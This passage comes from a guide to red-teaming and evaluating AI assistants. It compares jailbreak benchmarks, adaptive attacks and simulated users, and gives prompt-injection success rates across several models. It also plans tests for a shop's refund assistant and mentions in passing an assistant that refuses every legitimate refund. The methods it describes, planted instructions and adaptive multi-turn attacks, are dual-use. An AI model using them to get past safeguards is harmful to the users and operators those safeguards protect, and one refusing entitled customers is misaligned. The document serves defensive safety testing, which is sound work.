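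OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a related bias in one of its tests, a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that those earlier models are expected to do worse on the set than Astra, as they do, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat them.

Overfitting is a more lasting problem. Once developers train or adjust a model on past findings, its results on similar tests improve faster than its general resistance. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* measures this gap in two small models that IBM researchers trained to follow only instructions marked for execution with a special notation. The training data included 130,000 examples with planted instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted 90.3% of planted instructions in material like its training data and 79.0% in less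 familiar material. The 8-billion-parameter model resisted 83.6% and 75.9%. The training clearly carried over, since the conventionally trained versions resisted less than 3% overall, but a test on familiar material alone would have overstated the improvement.

Held-out tests reveal this kind of gap. In OpenAI's fixed set, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also built some of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. For prompt injection, it commissioned an outside test. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, but Gray Swan's collection of 1,810 attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% when the attacker could make 15 attempts. Repetition doesn't fully explain the difference, because at a constant failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 attempts would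 succeed only about 3% of the time. Overfitting to GPT-Red might contribute, but Gray Swan's attacks may also be harder. They had a 27.0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra did improve on Sol against attacks from outside OpenAI.

The 100 requests that the shop keeps from its developers serve the same purpose, but a held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time the developers see the score on it and try again, they learn a little about what passes, even if they never read the requests. The shop should therefore replace part of the set regularly.

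AI companies revise their tests as models improve and threats change. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its simulated conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. When Anthropic changed the tasks and the grader in an adaptive hacking test for Fable 5.1, it reran the test on three earlier models, which kept the comparison fair. New test material can also come from outside the company. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts that helps to identify emerging risks.

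### Separate results in practice

The LLMON researchers began with two published benchmarks, OPI and ASB, which hide instructions in ordinary text and in the results of an agent's tools. IBM's security team then looked for weaknesses a fixed benchmark would miss, using ARES with 808 seeds, roughly 15,000 prompts and 20-turn adaptive conversations. The table gives attack success rates after the LLMON training, with ARES's robustness scores converted to the same scale.

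| Test | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| OPI benchmark | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| ASB benchmark | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| ARES, instructions planted in material the model reads | 15.4% | 20.2% |
| ARES, instructions in the user's own message | 62.9% | 67.3% |
| ARES, adaptive conversations | 72.0% | 63.0% |

A developer who stopped after the benchmarks would have thought both models were nearly safe. The notation was never meant to stop a user from asking for something harmful, so the high rates in the last two rows do not surprise its designers. But an application that takes messages from the public has to deal with them.

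The simple average of the three ARES rows is about 50% for both models, but choosing between them still involves a trade-off. The larger model holds up better in long conversations, while the smaller one is better at ignoring planted instructions. The ARES team used its own seeds instead of starting from the benchmark failures, so gaps in the benchmarks did not limit its search.

Anthropic likewise reports single messages, simulated conversations and adaptive attacks separately for Fable 5.1. Policy experts write the simulated user's persona, goal and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The adaptive attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target and go back to earlier points. These are the results for suicide and self-harm, with no system prompt.

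| Model | Harmless replies to single messages | Simulated conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) |

The models rank in nearly opposite orders in the two columns. The margins of error are too wide to establish either ranking, but the single-message scores clearly don't predict the conversation scores. The drop is too large to be explained only by the extra chances to fail in a conversation. A model that handled each reply correctly 99.3% of the time would get through ten replies without a failure 93% of the time. Fable 5.1's conversation score rose to 94% with the system prompt from Claude.ai, so the shop has good reason to test its whole assistant and not the bare model.

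A new model version can also improve on some tests and get worse on others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on harmful single messages. In simulated conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

OpenAI's tests of Astra count different things. The fixed jailbreak test measures the share of attacks that the model refused. The model passes the adaptive test only if it withstands every attempt the attacker's budget allows. The mental health test, which uses simulated users, measures the share of the model's messages that are safe. If one reply in a 20-reply conversation is unsafe, the model scores 95% on OpenAI's measure, but Anthropic would count the whole conversation as a failure.

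Google publishes less detail. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes combining large-scale evaluations with red-teaming. But the safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card come from automated evaluations, and the card states that they are not results of human evaluation or red-teaming.

### A plan for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop has $6,000 to test three monthly versions of its assistant. Using the earlier cost estimates, it could divide the money like this.

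| Part of the plan | What it pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scan | Writing 300 requests and running them on all three versions | $1,470 |
| Adaptive attack | Set-up and two searches, each with 20 goals and up to 200 queries per goal | $1,286 |
| Simulated users | Set-up and two rounds of 300 conversations | $3,016 |
| Reserve | Nearly four hours of reading conversations that the judges passed | $228 |

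Simulated users take half the budget, nearly all of it for set-up and review.

The first version goes through all three tests. In the search, 14 of the 20 goals start from requests that failed in the scan, and the other six cover areas where the scan found nothing or had no requests. The 300 conversations include the two groups of 100 described above. The remaining 100 involve customers who are entitled to their refunds, and are included because an assistant that refuses everyone would pass every other test.

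Later versions get only the scan unless something triggers the second search and the second round of conversations. A change of model, tools or refund policy should trigger both, even if the scan is clean. So should a significant rise in failures on the same requests, or a complaint about a failure the tests don't cover. A single refund on another customer's order blocks the release, whichever test finds it. If both later versions trigger the full sequence, the shop should find more money or postpone one of them.

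Before it sees any results, the shop should decide when testing will stop, since a team that stops once the numbers look good will underestimate the failure rate. Each search ends when the database shows a forbidden refund or after 200 queries. If five successful searches in a row point to the same repair, the developers make it and the team moves any remaining goals to unexplored areas. Testing of a version ends when the planned runs are complete and every blocking failure has been fixed and retested.

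If the budget runs out before any search finds a failure, the shop can still put an upper limit on how often such searches would succeed. Twenty unsuccessful searches are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and the six undirected searches alone are compatible with a rate of up to 39%.

At the end of the first month, the shop's report might contain these three numbers.

| Test | Result | What it measures |
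|---|---|---|
| Fixed scan | 12 of 300 requests (4%) | Failures on a fixed list, for comparison with the next version |
| Adaptive attack | 9 of 20 goals (45%) | What an attacker can achieve with 200 queries per goal |
| Simulated users | 18 of 100 conversations (18%) | How often a determined customer succeeds with the new argument |

Their average is 22%, but this isn't the failure rate of any group of customers or attackers. If the shop allowed 400 queries per goal next time and the search reached 13 goals instead of 9, the average would rise to 29% with no change in the assistant. The report should also give separate search results for directed goals (8 of 14 reached) and undirected goals (1 of 6). The one undirected success may be the most useful finding of the month, because nothing in the scan pointed to it.

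### Whether to keep to a fixed order

Running the scan first exposes obvious faults before anyone spends ten hours reading conversations, and the scan takes few resources to repeat. A guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also starts with individual prompts, then moves to attack procedures and finally to the whole system.

The order does harm when a later test runs only if an earlier one found a problem. If the shop ran simulated users only after a scan had found something, an assistant with Fable 5.1's profile on self-harm might never undergo the test it fails in 40% of conversations. Scan results should be used to add work to the later tests, but not to cancel it.

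A new application may need the opposite order. A tester can't write 300 good requests before anyone knows how the assistant goes wrong, and a week of simulated customers and human exploration would show what to put in them. A shop that has just lost money to an organised fraud should start with an adaptive attack based on that fraud, because working through the tiers in order would delay the test that matters most.

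### When one tier is enough

A fixed scan is enough for a small change, such as a corrected spelling in the assistant's greeting, when the model, tools and policy stay the same. The shop only wants to know whether the change broke anything that worked before.

An adaptive attack is enough when one success would settle the question, for example whether anyone can talk the assistant into revealing a discount code. If the attack gets the code, the shop can fix the fault without first measuring how often simulated customers would get it.

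Simulated users may be enough on their own when a failure appears only over a whole conversation, as when a companion chatbot gradually encourages a lonely person to depend on it. A scan of single messages would add little in such cases.

The shop doesn't need any of the three tiers to test some rules. If the refund tool itself rejects any amount above the price paid, an ordinary software test can check that limit. No argument can then get the assistant to refund more, though it could still promise the customer too much.
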